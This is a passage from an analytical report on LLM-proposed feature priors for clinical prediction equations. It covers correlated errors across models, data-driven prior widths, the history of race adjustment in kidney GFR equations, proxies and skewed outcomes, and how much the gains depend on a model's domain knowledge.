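The measurements agree with this arithmetic. On the diabetes data, the displacement of Gemini's proposals was 0.72 both with one answer and with the average of 20. Averaging the answers to 20 different wordings of the prompt reduced the displacement slightly on the diabetes data but increased it on two house-price problems.

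Treating the answers as independent evidence makes a wrong prior harder to override. Some methods multiply the bell curves together, so that agreement between answers makes the combined prior narrower. On the diabetes data, 90% intervals from this pooling contained 76% of the true coefficients with one answer, but only 10% with 20 answers. In the race example, pooling 20 identical answers would reduce the prior's width from 0.2 to 0.045. Halving the error for the 10% group would then take about 5,600 patients instead of 280.

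Zou and Liu found that much of the shared error arose because the proposed coefficients describe each feature's effect by itself, not its effect when the other features stay the same. On the diabetes data, the proposed coefficients correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with coefficients fitted one feature at a time, but at only 0.44 to 0.61 with those from a regression on all the features. On the California house-price data, where the features are strongly correlated, this mismatch accounted for 97% of the squared displacement. Zou and Liu do not claim the same explanation for diabetes, because their estimate of the mismatch there was unstable.

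Better instructions hardly helped. Zou and Liu gave Gemini the correlations between all the features and told it to hold the other features fixed, but its answers for California still followed the single-feature effects. A clinical equation based on such proposals would count the effects of diabetes or poverty twice, once directly and once through race. Both companies' models would probably make this error in the same direction.

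Research on other tasks also suggests that different language models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, though the models may have seen some of the answers in training. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the more accurate models shared more of their errors, as did models from the same developer. As models improve, checking one against another may therefore become less useful for finding the mistakes that remain.

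### Setting the prior's width from the data

Averaging doesn't remove a shared error, so protection has to come from a wider prior, but the widths that language models state are unreliable. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested models by asking for numerical ranges on questions with known answers. According to Zou and Liu's summary, ranges that should have contained the truth 95% of the time did so only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model. Larger models gave more accurate answers, but extra reasoning brought no consistent improvement. Hobor and colleagues could correct the ranges afterwards by widening them until they contained enough of the known answers. A hospital can't easily do the same for a race coefficient, because it doesn't know the true value of any similar coefficient.

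Zou and Liu instead kept the language model's proposed centres and let the patient data set the width. Their method chooses the width that makes the observed data most probable. For uncorrelated, standardised features it has a simple form:

τ² = average squared gap between the proposals and the data's own estimates − σ²/n

If the result is negative, the width is zero. The last term is the gap that noise alone would produce, so the prior widens and loses influence when the proposals are further from the data than that.

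They tested it on the artificial problem, where the true coefficients were random and Claude's proposals were therefore mostly wrong. With 20 training examples, using Claude's proposals and widths raised the log loss by 0.095 compared with a conventional prior centred on zero with a variance of 1. Setting the width from the data reduced this increase to 0.023, about a quarter as much. With 100 examples, the prior with the width set from the data no longer did any harm, but the prior with Claude's own widths still did. The size of the reduction depends on which conventional prior is used for comparison. Compared with one with a variance of 4, the prior with the width set from the data did no measurable harm.

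A third version reduced the harm further, to 0.010, by mixing the language model's prior with a vague one and weighting each by how well it explained the data. Even after fitting to the data, the mixture typically gave the wrong prior about 54% of the weight, because there were too few examples to clearly rule out a set of coefficients that were almost all wrong.

This protection can make predictions worse when the language model's proposals are good. On three problems where the model's prior was fairly accurate, the widths it proposed gave predictions 0.5% to 2.5% better than the widths learned from the data.

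A single learned width also does little to correct a wrong prior about a small group. Suppose the hospital has 100 patients and ten uncorrelated features. The language model is exactly right about nine of the coefficients and wrong by 0.5 about the tenth, which is for a group that makes up 10% of patients. If the noise has its expected size, the nine good proposals make the whole prior look trustworthy, and the learned width is narrower than the 0.2 that the language model stated. The remaining bias for the group is then 0.41, compared with 0.37 under the stated width. Zou and Liu's guarantee for uncorrelated features covers only the total squared error over all the coefficients, so the coefficient for race can still get worse.

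Giving each coefficient its own learned width would avoid this in principle. In Zou and Liu's tests, however, separate widths never clearly improved predictions. The resulting intervals were also far too narrow, containing at most 38% of the true coefficients when they should have contained 90%. Twenty examples are too few to judge each of ten proposals separately.

### Results on outside datasets

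Most of Zou and Liu's 18 outside problems were not medical, and all the proposals came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The researchers wrote the rule for selecting datasets before retrieving any, so they could not pick favourable ones.

With 20 training examples, the prior reduced error on six problems by 1.7% to 7.4% compared with the best conventional prior, but increased it on four by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four were artificial datasets whose descriptions did not match how the data arose, so a language model had little chance of supplying a good prior for them.

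More data did not always reduce the harm. When the training set grew from 20 to 50 examples, the increase in error fell from 17.5% to 5.3% on the air-quality problem but rose from 8.8% to 15% on a dataset about votes cast per head of population. The true coefficients in the voting dataset were far larger than the proposed ones, and the extra examples probably improved the estimates made without a prior faster than they removed the prior's bias.

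Four priors were harmful. The rule that accepts a prior only if it is close enough to a first estimate from the data rejected the prior in both artificial cases every time, but it accepted the air-quality prior in every trial and the voting prior in about two-thirds of them. The mixture was safer, with an error at most 7.5% above that of the best option, compared with up to 13.9% for the accept-or-reject rule.

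Results on the two medical problems in the main test don't show whether clinical priors would do better. On diabetes, Claude's prior changed the error by less than 1% compared with the best conventional prior, a difference that could be due to chance. On breast cancer, with 20 training examples, Claude's prior lowered the log loss by 11% compared with a weak conventional prior, while Gemini's raised it by 16%. The errors in the two models' proposals correlated at 0.985, so even a small difference between priors could determine whether predictions for patients get better or worse.

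## When a group difference belongs in a medical prediction

The calculations so far assumed that the true coefficient for race was known, so any other value counted as an error. Doctors often disagree about that value. Even when they agree that it isn't zero, they may disagree about whether an equation should use it. So part of the dispute over feature priors is about what counts as bias, and more accurate experiments would not settle that part.

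### Where group differences come from

Some differences between groups have a biological basis. About one breast cancer in a hundred occurs in a man, so in a population with equal numbers of men and women, being female multiplies the odds by roughly 100, which corresponds to a coefficient of 4.6. An equation that left out sex would greatly overstate men's risk, and a prior that pulled the coefficient towards zero would do the same to a lesser degree.

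Other differences reflect living conditions or access to care. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), Black Americans are over three times as likely as White Americans to develop kidney failure. A race coefficient that captures this difference may predict well, but race probably stands in for factors like poverty and late treatment of high blood pressure. The coefficient would shrink if the equation included those factors directly, and it could be wrong in another city or decade.

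A difference can also be an error of past medicine, which later papers repeat because an earlier one published it.

All of these can look the same in a medical paper, as a table row with a coefficient for sex or race and an interval around it. A language model learns to predict such text, and that training doesn't require it to keep track of why a coefficient differs from zero. Corrections also enter the training text, but the older papers remain in it.

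A prior's centre and width also don't show what causes a group difference, and Zou and Liu's program ignores the rationale that might give that cause. A language model could therefore propose a prior for an outdated race adjustment that is as narrow as the prior for the effect of sex on breast cancer.

### How the kidney adjustment worked

The best-known race adjustment in medicine concerns the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood that the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, age and sex. Until 2021, the standard US equations also depended on whether the patient was Black.

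In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) trace the adjustment to a 1999 equation. Muscle produces creatinine, and the equation's developers justified the adjustment by claiming that Black people have more muscle on average. The equation raised every Black patient's estimate by 21%, and a later version raised it by 16%. These equations use logarithms, so the 16% increase corresponds to a coefficient of 0.15 for being Black.

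Suppose a Black man and a White man of the same age have the same creatinine level, and the equation without the race coefficient gives both an estimate of 18. The coefficient raises the Black man's estimate by 16%, to 20.9. US patients can begin to accumulate waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below, so only the White man qualifies. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* reports that, in a cohort of Black patients with chronic kidney disease, estimates fell below 20 a median of 1.9 years sooner without the race coefficient.

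The adjustment had some support from earlier studies, which had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured kidney function. But some of those studies included few Black patients, and the muscle explanation lacked good evidence. The equation also applied one average difference to everyone recorded as Black, including people with ancestors from several continents.

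### Removing race in 2021

In 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to reconsider the equation. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, the task force compared 26 approaches over ten months, weighing accuracy against practical matters such as the availability of laboratory tests. In 2021, it recommended an equation that does not include race.

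*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) tested the accuracy of old and new equations on 4,050 people, 14% of them Black, whose GFR had been measured directly. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. Rounding can make the gaps differ slightly from the other columns.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap |
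|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| Same equation, race adjustment deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| New creatinine equation, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, with race | 2.5 too high | 0.6 too high | 1.9 |

Removing race more than doubled the gap between the groups. Refitting the equation did not make the gap smaller than it was after deleting the adjustment, but it divided the error more evenly. Inker and colleagues also varied the share of Black participants in the fitting data from none to all, which changed how the error was divided between the groups but did not change the gap.

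A prior that fixes the race coefficient at zero would work the same way. Suppose the true gap is 7.6 and 20% of a hospital's patients are Black, as in the invented example. If the errors average to zero over all patients, the fitted equation would be 6.1 too low for Black patients and 1.5 too high for the others. The error for a group's members would be larger if the group made up a smaller share of the patients.

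Adding a better measurement helped more than either way of removing race. Cystatin C is a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. When the old equation used both substances, its race adjustment fell from 16% to 8%. The new race-free equation with both was more accurate than the one with creatinine alone and had a smaller gap between groups. The race adjustment had evidently been making up for the weaknesses of creatinine as a measure.

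Jeong and colleagues suggest that language models could help decide which features to collect. For predicting kidney function, advice to measure cystatin C would be more useful than any coefficient for race.

### What changed for patients

The US transplant network stopped hospitals from using race-based estimates for the waiting list in July 2022. From January 2023, it also required hospitals to search old records for Black patients who would have qualified earlier without the adjustment, and to credit those patients with the lost time.

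Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the results in national data up to June 2025. More than 21,000 Black candidates received credit, a median of 1.7 years each, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. Their transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off. The rate for other patients did not change significantly, though Khazanchi said a growing supply of kidneys might explain this (Oza, 2026, *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*).

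Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit. Obayemi and colleagues found that 109 of 274 candidates at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago received credit, and 104 had no suitable laboratory result in the hospital's system. The remedy worked best for people who had seen doctors regularly, because only they had the necessary records.

### The case for keeping race

The best argument for keeping race is that an estimate of 75 should indicate the same kidney function whatever the patient's race, a property called calibration. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* uses data from Inker and colleagues to argue that the 2009 equation, which included race, had this property and that the 2021 equation, which omits race, lacks it. If removing race makes the same estimate correspond to different kidney function in different groups, then the race-free equation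 is the biased one by the usual statistical standard.

Whether a group difference belongs in a prediction depends partly on which patients one checks. In the cohort of Black patients with kidney disease, an earlier analysis found that leaving out the race coefficient increased the error across the full range of kidney function. The later analysis of transplant eligibility found the opposite near the transplant threshold, where the adjusted estimates were higher than the measured values. An adjustment can therefore improve average calibration and still be wrong for patients near the threshold, who have the most at stake.

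The effect of an error also depends on the decision being made. Underestimating kidney function brings a transplant referral forward, but it may also lead a doctor to prescribe too little of a drug that the kidneys remove. Calibration cannot show which of these errors is worse.

The calibration argument is strongest where no better measurement is available. AJMC, a US journal on managed care, reports that removing race without adding more precise blood markers may harm Black patients. A hospital that can measure only creatinine has to accept some error in one group or the other.

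### Heart disease and the debate in 2026

The older US calculator for heart attack and stroke may have erred in the other direction, by giving Black patients a higher ten-year risk than other patients with the same risk factors. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, an overview from a US health policy organisation, notes that this could lead doctors to prescribe statins disproportionately to Black patients.

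In 2023, the American Heart Association published replacement equations called PREVENT, which leave out race. An optional version includes a deprivation index based on the patient's postcode. If Black patients' higher risk comes from living conditions, a calculator with neither race nor deprivation would understate it, and some patients would miss treatment. The index captures some of the information about living conditions without treating every Black patient as deprived.

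Medicine is still moving away from race adjustments, but slowly. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have given them up. Twelve health systems around Philadelphia agreed to drop race from four algorithms, according to AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*. Yet Oza reports that dozens of clinical tools still use race.

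Even the kidney equation is still disputed. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that US health systems have adopted the race-free version unevenly. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still urging hospitals to use race-free estimates in decisions about medication. *Urological impact of race-free estimated glomerular filtration rate equations* notes that the European federation of laboratory medicine opposes the 2021 change. A language model's training text therefore contains current disagreement as well as outdated claims, and the appropriate prior may depend on the country.

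### What older papers might put into a prior

Two decades of kidney research used the race adjustment. If a researcher asks a language model for coefficients in an equation that predicts kidney injury from creatinine and race, the model could draw on that research and propose a negative coefficient for being Black, on the grounds that the same creatinine level means healthier kidneys in a Black patient.

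If halving GFR quadruples the odds of injury, the coefficient for the logarithm of GFR is −2. Multiplying it by 0.15 gives a coefficient of about −0.30 for being Black, which lowers the odds by 26%. The rationale could cite a real equation from a respected journal, so a reviewer without specialist knowledge might accept it.

A model might equally propose zero, because its training text also includes criticism of the adjustment. Earlier audits found that language models repeated debunked claims about race, but none of the experiments on feature priors tested this case. The California Health Care Foundation warns more generally that clinical tools built with AI could embed and spread existing biases.

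Old records can contain the race adjustment even if the language model doesn't use it. If a hospital's GFR column was calculated with the earlier equation, Black patients' values are 16% higher than other patients' at the same creatinine level, and deleting the race column doesn't remove that increase. A language model would reasonably rate GFR as an important predictor of kidney injury, and that high rating would help keep the effect of the old race coefficient in the new prediction equation.

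### Why deleting race is not enough

Insurance status and postcode can act as proxies for race in much the same way. Suppose the kidney hospital deletes the race variable, and a language model wrongly proposes that public insurance and living in a poor district each double the odds of injury. The hospital has too few patients to correct either coefficient. The shares below are invented.

| Feature | Black patients | White patients | Resulting difference in log-odds |
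|---|---|---|---|
| Public insurance | 50% | 20% | 0.21 |
| Poor district | 60% | 10% | 0.35 |
| Both together | | | 0.55 |

A difference of 0.55 puts a typical Black patient's odds 74% above a typical White patient's, even though the equation has no race feature and nobody mentioned race in the prompt. For comparison, a direct coefficient of 0.69 on race would have doubled the odds.

Deleting the proxies as well could remove useful information. Patients with poor insurance, for example, may arrive at hospital later and sicker, in which case insurance status helps predict their risk. As with race, whether to keep a proxy depends on whether it reflects something that affects this patient's outcome and whether the hospital could measure that thing directly.

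The task description can also reveal group membership to the language model. Jeong and colleagues tested diabetes data with eight clinical features, none of which records ethnicity or sex. But the optional background text in their prompt describes the patients as women of Pima Indian heritage. This could help the model draw on relevant research, or lead it to apply a generalisation about the group to every score.

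In *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare*, Zhou, Di Eugenio and Cheng (2024) found that language models of that time could infer patients' demographic details from conversations that did not state them, with serious biases. A prompt with only feature names gives the model fewer clues, so this is a larger problem for direct predictions than for feature priors.

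### When the recorded outcome is skewed

An equation can disadvantage a group through the outcome it predicts, whatever features it uses. The standard example is the US care programme that used health spending as a proxy for health need, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The algorithm did not use race, but at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

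An accurate feature prior would not have helped, because the fault lies in the choice of outcome, which the researcher makes before writing the prompt. A language model asked to predict health spending could correctly propose a negative coefficient for being Black, because less is spent on Black patients. Every step would be statistically sound, but the equation would still direct care away from people who needed it.

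Diagnoses can be skewed too. Keeling notes that US screening tools for dementia, for example, are less reliable for racial minorities.

The race adjustment may have affected one of the datasets used to test feature priors in this way. Jeong and colleagues predicted chronic kidney disease in 38,976 intensive-care patients, with ethnicity among the possible features. They counted patients as having the disease if the hospital had recorded a diagnosis code for it. The records come from years when the adjustment was standard. Doctors commonly diagnose the disease when GFR falls below 60, and a Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 55 would have had an adjusted one of 64. Some Black patients with the disease may therefore be labeled as not having it. A language model that scored ethnicity as useful for this task might partly be predicting which patients went undiagnosed.

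### A value judgement inside a prompt

The wording of a prompt can also determine whether a group difference counts. In one test, Jeong and colleagues used data on criminal defendants in Florida to predict who was at high risk of reoffending. In some runs, they showed the language model an example of a good answer. The example gives year of birth an importance of 0.1 out of 1, with the explanation that the year is not directly relevant to reoffending and that using it "may introduce unwanted biases".

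That explanation combines a factual claim with a moral one. The factual claim is doubtful because younger people reoffend more often, and criminologists have long treated age as a strong predictor. The moral claim is reasonable, since many people would object to giving defendants longer sentences because of their age. But a score of 0.1 could mean either that age doesn't predict reoffending or that it shouldn't count. A language model that imitates the example may lower the scores of other demographic features for either reason.

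Medicine usually treats age differently. If each year of age raises the odds of an outcome by 5%, an 80-year-old has about 2.7 times the odds of a 60-year-old with the same laboratory values. An equation without age would give them the same risk, which might lead to too little monitoring for the older patient and too much for the younger one. Zhou and colleagues point out that a fairness measure requiring equal predictions for all age groups would penalise a model for correctly predicting that people over 90 are more likely to die within a year.

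Such a judgement can easily be copied into a prompt for a different prediction. The published appendix to LLM-Select prints the same example, including its reference to a defendant, in the prompt for predicting diabetes. This may be only a copying error in the appendix, and the default prompts contain no examples. If the researchers used this example, they told the language model that year of birth hardly matters for a disease that becomes more common with age.

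A hospital could avoid the confusion by asking the language model only how strongly a feature predicts the outcome. Its doctors could decide separately whether to use the feature, and write down their reasons. A low score for age or race would then mean only that the feature is a weak predictor, a claim the doctors could check against patient records.

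## How much the priors depend on what the model knows about a medical field

A language model can judge how strongly a feature predicts an outcome only if it has learned something about the disease. But its priors can improve predictions even without that knowledge, because any narrow prior centred on zero shrinks noisy coefficients, which often helps when there are few patients. The model may also have memorised the test data, or a tutorial that lists the coefficients, and this would not help a hospital predict outcomes for its own patients. Researchers can therefore learn little from comparing medical fields until they have shown that the model's medical knowledge improves the predictions.

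### Knowledge, memory or plain shrinkage

Hiding the feature names shows how much of a gain comes from shrinkage alone. Zou and Liu replaced the real names with "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on, replaced the description of the data with a sentence that gave no information, and asked for the coefficients again. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same neutral prior every time, with a centre of zero and a width of 1 for each coefficient. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite proposed centres at or near zero on all 28 problems, mostly with widths between 0.3 and 0.5. When the researchers forbade zeros, the signs were right 52% of the time, which is about chance.

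On the breast cancer data, Claude's prior did no better than the weak conventional prior when the feature names were hidden, so shrinkage alone can't explain the 11% reduction in log loss with real names. That reduction had disappeared by 80 training examples.

Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, ran a similar test on a model that chooses features. They gave the small model Qwen2.5-7B summary statistics for each feature, such as its average and range, along with either its real name, a meaningless name or the name of another feature. The model had to choose the same number of features each time. On data from the remote monitoring of Parkinson's disease, the chosen features explained 30% of the variation in the outcome with meaningless names and 71% with real ones.

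That was the largest effect in the test. On three non-medical classification problems, real names raised the AUC by only 1.6 points on average. Even for Parkinson's disease, a prediction model that used all 19 features explained 88% of the variation. The names clearly carried useful information, but using it to discard features still made predictions worse.

Wrong column descriptions can distort a language model's priors, though mostly when the column names are uninformative. Zou and Liu kept the names and shuffled the one-line descriptions among them. On 17 of the 28 problems, the new priors were nearly the same as the old ones because the model relied on the names. But in a dataset on the energy use of buildings, where the columns are called X1 to X8, the model relied on the wrong descriptions, and in the worst case the error rose to 53% above that of the weak conventional prior. If a hospital's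 columns have names like "LAB_0417", a mistake in its list of codes would likewise end up in the prior.

These results don't distinguish understanding from memory, because a model needs the feature names for both. Zou and Liu therefore collected data on 1,434 New York City home sales from May and June 2026, after the models they tested had been trained. With 20 training examples, Gemini's prior reduced the error by 5.8% compared with the best conventional prior. The advantage fell to 2.2% with 50 examples and disappeared by 100.

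Some of the benefit still came from shrinkage. Gemini's prior cut the error by 10% compared with the weak conventional prior, which had a width of 1. Its neutral prior with hidden names cut the error by about 5%, just by being narrower. Knowledge about housing therefore accounted for roughly half of the improvement.

Because the sales are new, the model can't have memorized the individual records, but it could still have memorized a general relationship, such as that larger homes cost more. A hospital wants a prior to reflect general medical relationships that the model has memorized, provided they are true and apply to its patients.

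A further test by Zou and Liu used problems with no published coefficients. They generated data from three formulas, including one for pressure loss in a pipe, and described the setting to Gemini without giving the formula. Gemini got the sign of every relevant variable right and assigned exactly zero to every irrelevant one, but it got the magnitudes wrong. With 20 examples, its prior beat a strong conventional prior on two problems and tied on the third. So a language model can work out the signs of coefficients that it hasn't seen in print. This skill may be less useful in medicine, because few diseases follow a formula as closely as pressure loss in a pipe does.

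### Common chronic diseases

Vukadin and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between diseases, because they used the same method, LAAT, and the same language model on seven medical datasets. They trained logistic regression on a few people with each outcome and tested it on everyone else. The table gives the AUCs using feature scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Outcome | Plain regression, 10 people per outcome | LAAT, 1 person per outcome | LAAT, 10 people per outcome | Gain with 10 |
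|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above-average body fat | 84.4 | 89.6 | 90.2 | 5.8 |
| Diabetes (768 people) | 73.8 | 78.9 | 79.6 | 5.8 |
| Liver disease | 67.4 | 73.4 | 73.9 | 6.5 |
| Diabetes (large US survey) | 71.8 | 75.1 | 78.5 | 6.7 |
| Chronic heart failure in heart attack patients | 59.3 | 58.3 | 67.2 | 7.9 |
| Contraceptive use | 56.5 | 61.6 | 64.9 | 8.4 |
| Breast cancer recurrence | 61.6 | 73.9 | 74.2 | 12.6 |

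LAAT's final AUC was much lower for heart failure than for diabetes, but its gain over plain regression was larger. The lower AUC does not by itself show that the language model knew less about heart failure, because some outcomes are harder to predict from the recorded features.

The results with one person per outcome are more informative because they mostly reflect the language model's scores; a regression can learn almost nothing from two people. For liver disease and the smaller diabetes dataset, these results were within a point of those with ten people per outcome. For heart failure, they were only 8 points better than random guessing, and using ten people per outcome added another 9 points. Scores from the other two models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, did no better for heart failure. This pattern is consistent with the models having less knowledge of complications after a heart attack,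 but it would also arise if the useful features differed between hospitals.

These datasets are all public, so the language models' training data may include them or articles about them. Vukadin and colleagues acknowledge that LAAT depends on general knowledge that may vary between fields, but they did not measure that knowledge separately.

### Intensive care and private patient data

Private data protect better against memorisation. Jeong and colleagues built three datasets from MIMIC-IV, a restricted database of US hospital records, each with about 3,000 features. The task was to identify intensive-care patients diagnosed with chronic kidney disease, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition) or heart failure. GPT-4 scored each feature based on its name, and the researchers trained prediction models on the top-scoring 30%.

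Averaged over the three diseases, GPT-4's selection performed about as well as HSIC-Lasso, a conventional method that selects features from patient data, and clearly better than random selection. In the same study, GPT-4 did best overall on four tasks from a US census survey, such as predicting income and employment. The difference may mean that GPT-4 had less knowledge of intensive care than of the census topics, or that the conventional methods worked better on the hospital data.

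GPT-4 can't have memorised these exact tables, because the researchers built them from records that are not public. It could still have learned from the many published studies of MIMIC patients. All three diseases are also common, so the experiment tests GPT-4 on specialised data rather than on obscure medical knowledge.

Capstick and colleagues tested AutoElicit on data that were private and unusual. Sensors in the homes of 78 people with dementia recorded their activity and physiology, and urine tests from 371 days showed whether they had a urinary tract infection. Priors from all three language models improved accuracy at every training size. With about 15 labelled days, the equation using these priors was as accurate as a conventional one fitted after another 220 days of collecting labels.

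Although the sensor data were new to the models, the disease was familiar. In one version of the prompt, the researchers added expert advice that past infections, waking at night and frequent bathroom use all point to an infection. GPT-3.5's priors already linked all three to a higher chance of infection, so the advice improved accuracy only slightly. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the results because the data were new, but the experiment can't show how the method would perform on a disease that few doctors have written about.

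### Cancer and retrieved literature

Cancer genetics is a harder test because a language model has to assess hundreds of genes that don't appear in most text. For LLM-Lasso, Zhang and colleagues used unpublished measurements of 1,592 genes to distinguish one type of lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, from each of two others, with 130 samples in one comparison and 161 in the other. They also distinguished two types of lung cancer in 1,017 public samples.

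The LLM-Lasso paper tested its method with and without passages from OMIM, a database of human genes and the diseases associated with them. With the passages, the method made fewer errors than without them, and fewer than conventional methods, while using fewer genes. This suggests that the language models' training had left gaps in their knowledge, which looking up the literature partly filled.

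When the researchers checked the search, it returned 91% of the passages it should have ranked first and 79% of those it should have placed in the top 50. These figures measure how well the search matched wording, not whether the passages were medically relevant.

*Exploring Large Language Models for Feature Selection* (2024) also presents a method that retrieves extra information about each feature before a language model selects features to predict how long cancer patients will live. *ReToP* (2026), a study of hospital records, describes this method as a remedy for language models' limited knowledge of specialised features, including those in healthcare, but adds that writing descriptions for many features takes specialist knowledge and a lot of work.

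A language model may have learned a lot about a rare cancer if researchers have studied it heavily, so the number of patients with a disease is a poor guide to how much a model has learned about it. Glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, is uncommon but has a very large research literature. Evans and colleagues (2025), whom Zou and Liu cite, report that priors from language models can improve survival analyses of the disease.

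Differences in how much the priors help across cancers are also hard to attribute to the model's knowledge. Statsformer, the later method from Zhang and colleagues, helped far more with leukaemia than with breast or lung cancer, although researchers have written far more about breast and lung cancer. But the leukaemia dataset was small, and any reasonable prior helps more with a small sample.

The way researchers extract a prior can matter more than the disease. The gap between LoID and AutoElicit on the same kidney disease data was far larger than any difference between diseases in the LAAT results. To rank medical fields by how much language models know about them, a study would have to use the same method and model for every field, with similar numbers of patients and outcomes that are equally hard to predict.

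### Larger and newer models

If the problem is that the model knows too little about a field, a more capable model might solve it, and early results suggested this. Jeong and colleagues compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with three sizes of Llama 2, an openly available model from 2023. GPT-4 chose good features consistently and was the least sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The smallest Llama 2 model did well on a dataset about YouTube but little better than random on one about basketball. Larger models' scores also agreed more closely with standard statistical measures of feature importance.

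Newer models also produced better priors for some medical data. In the heart disease test by Capstick and colleagues, GPT-3.5's priors were often neutral and made no difference to accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 produced considerably better priors.

In cancer genetics, the pattern was less regular. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models with LLM-Lasso, and the larger ones generally did better, especially with retrieved passages. But OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, did worse than GPT-4o, and the retrieved passages made DeepSeek-R1's results worse. The researchers suspect that some models handle long passages of medical text poorly.

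Memar and colleagues compared Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from a different developer. On their three regression problems, the features Llama chose explained 68% of the variation on average, compared with 57% for Qwen. The comparison is uneven because Llama kept 61% of all the features and Qwen kept 30%. For Parkinson's disease, the only medical dataset in the final test, the two models tied at 89%.

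That figure is higher than the 71% in the hidden-names test because the main test also named the dataset and the outcome. The comparison is rough, since the number of features may have differed too, but it suggests that the task description can matter as much as the model's size.

Longer reasoning did not reliably help in Hobor and colleagues' experiments either, but those used general numerical questions, so the result may not hold for clinical coefficients.

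A hospital's choice between two current models could still determine whether a prior helps or harms. On the breast cancer data, Claude's prior improved predictions, while the prior from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, made them worse. Newer models may also keep making the same kind of mistake. Zou and Liu found that a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash gave more accurate coefficients for California house prices than the model they had used, but its errors still had a correlation of 0.96 with Claude's. Much of the shared error arose because the models reported each feature's effect by itself, and more medical knowledge would not necessarily change that.

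Extra medical training might also help, but these comparisons hardly test it because they mostly used general-purpose models. Capstick and colleagues suggest that future research could train a language model on relevant literature. However, Jeong and other colleagues reported in 2024 that adapting general models to medicine had limited impact, though that research did not concern feature priors.

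### Where knowledge is likely to be thin

Jeong and colleagues warn that feature selection by language models may work poorly in extremely specialised or rare fields. Their experiments did not include such a field, so the warning is based on how language models learn. A model learns a relationship more reliably if many texts describe it. For a rare disease, there may be only a few small studies, often with conflicting results. A few case reports can show that a symptom occurs but provide little evidence of how strongly it predicts an outcome.

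Retrieval can't fully make up for gaps in the model's knowledge. It helps when good studies exist but the model fails to recall them or they weren't in its training data. If the only available study followed 30 patients, the retrieved passage will be as uncertain as the model's own answer, and perhaps more persuasive.

Local variables present a different problem, because a model may have the relevant medical knowledge but be unable to link it to the column name. A hospital may record a blood test under an internal code, or combine several measurements into its own score. LAAT requires features that someone can describe in ordinary language. Even a clear name can be misleading if the model lacks information about how the hospital works, as with the counts of ordered tests in the kidney study by Skinner and colleagues.

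A language model's training ends on a certain date, so the model can lack knowledge of biomarkers and other tests that researchers validate later. Cystatin C is now a well-known measure of kidney function, but a model trained before the main studies of it would have had little basis for rating it above creatinine. Retrieval is most promising for these newer tests, because the missing information is recent and specific.

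Language models may also have less training data about populations that appear rarely in English-language research. Suppose a hospital in rural Indonesia uses a model to get priors about kidney injury. The training data probably covers mostly patients in North America, Europe and China, who differ from the hospital's patients in diet, infections, medicines and access to care. The model could give a confident answer based on those patients, and the hospital couldn't tell from the answer where the numbers came from.

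A language model that does well on medical datasets may do worse in a field where local conditions matter. Vukadin and colleagues used LAAT to predict whether electricity prices in New South Wales, Australia, would rise or fall. With ten examples of each outcome, plain regression had an AUC of 72.6. Scores from Gemini reduced it to 68.4 and scores from Llama to 67.4, while scores from GPT-4o mini raised it slightly, to 74.1. Gemini had been the best of the three on most of the medical datasets.

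### Neutral ignorance and invented answers

A language model that lacks knowledge can propose a neutral prior, as Claude and Gemini did when the names were hidden. It can also confidently invent an answer, which is much more dangerous.

GPT-3.5 gave neutral priors for heart disease. Capstick and colleagues call this reassuring, because the model seemed to default to an uninformative prior when it was uncertain.

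In a test of LLM-Lasso, Zhang and colleagues replaced the names of 800 genes in the lymphoma data with random strings, after checking that none was the name of a real gene. GPT-4o analysed the strings as if they were genes and invented much of its analysis. Features selected directly from its scores gave noticeably worse results than features chosen at random. LLM-Lasso, however, was about as accurate as the ordinary lasso, because cross-validation reduced the influence of the scores.

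The results of the two kinds of test may differ because "feature_1" is obviously a placeholder, whereas a random string in a list of genes looks like a gene name. This explanation is uncertain because the models and prompts also differed. If it is right, hospital data are closer to the dangerous case of the random strings, because a code such as "NT3-R" in a list of blood tests looks like a real test, and a model might invent a meaning for it.

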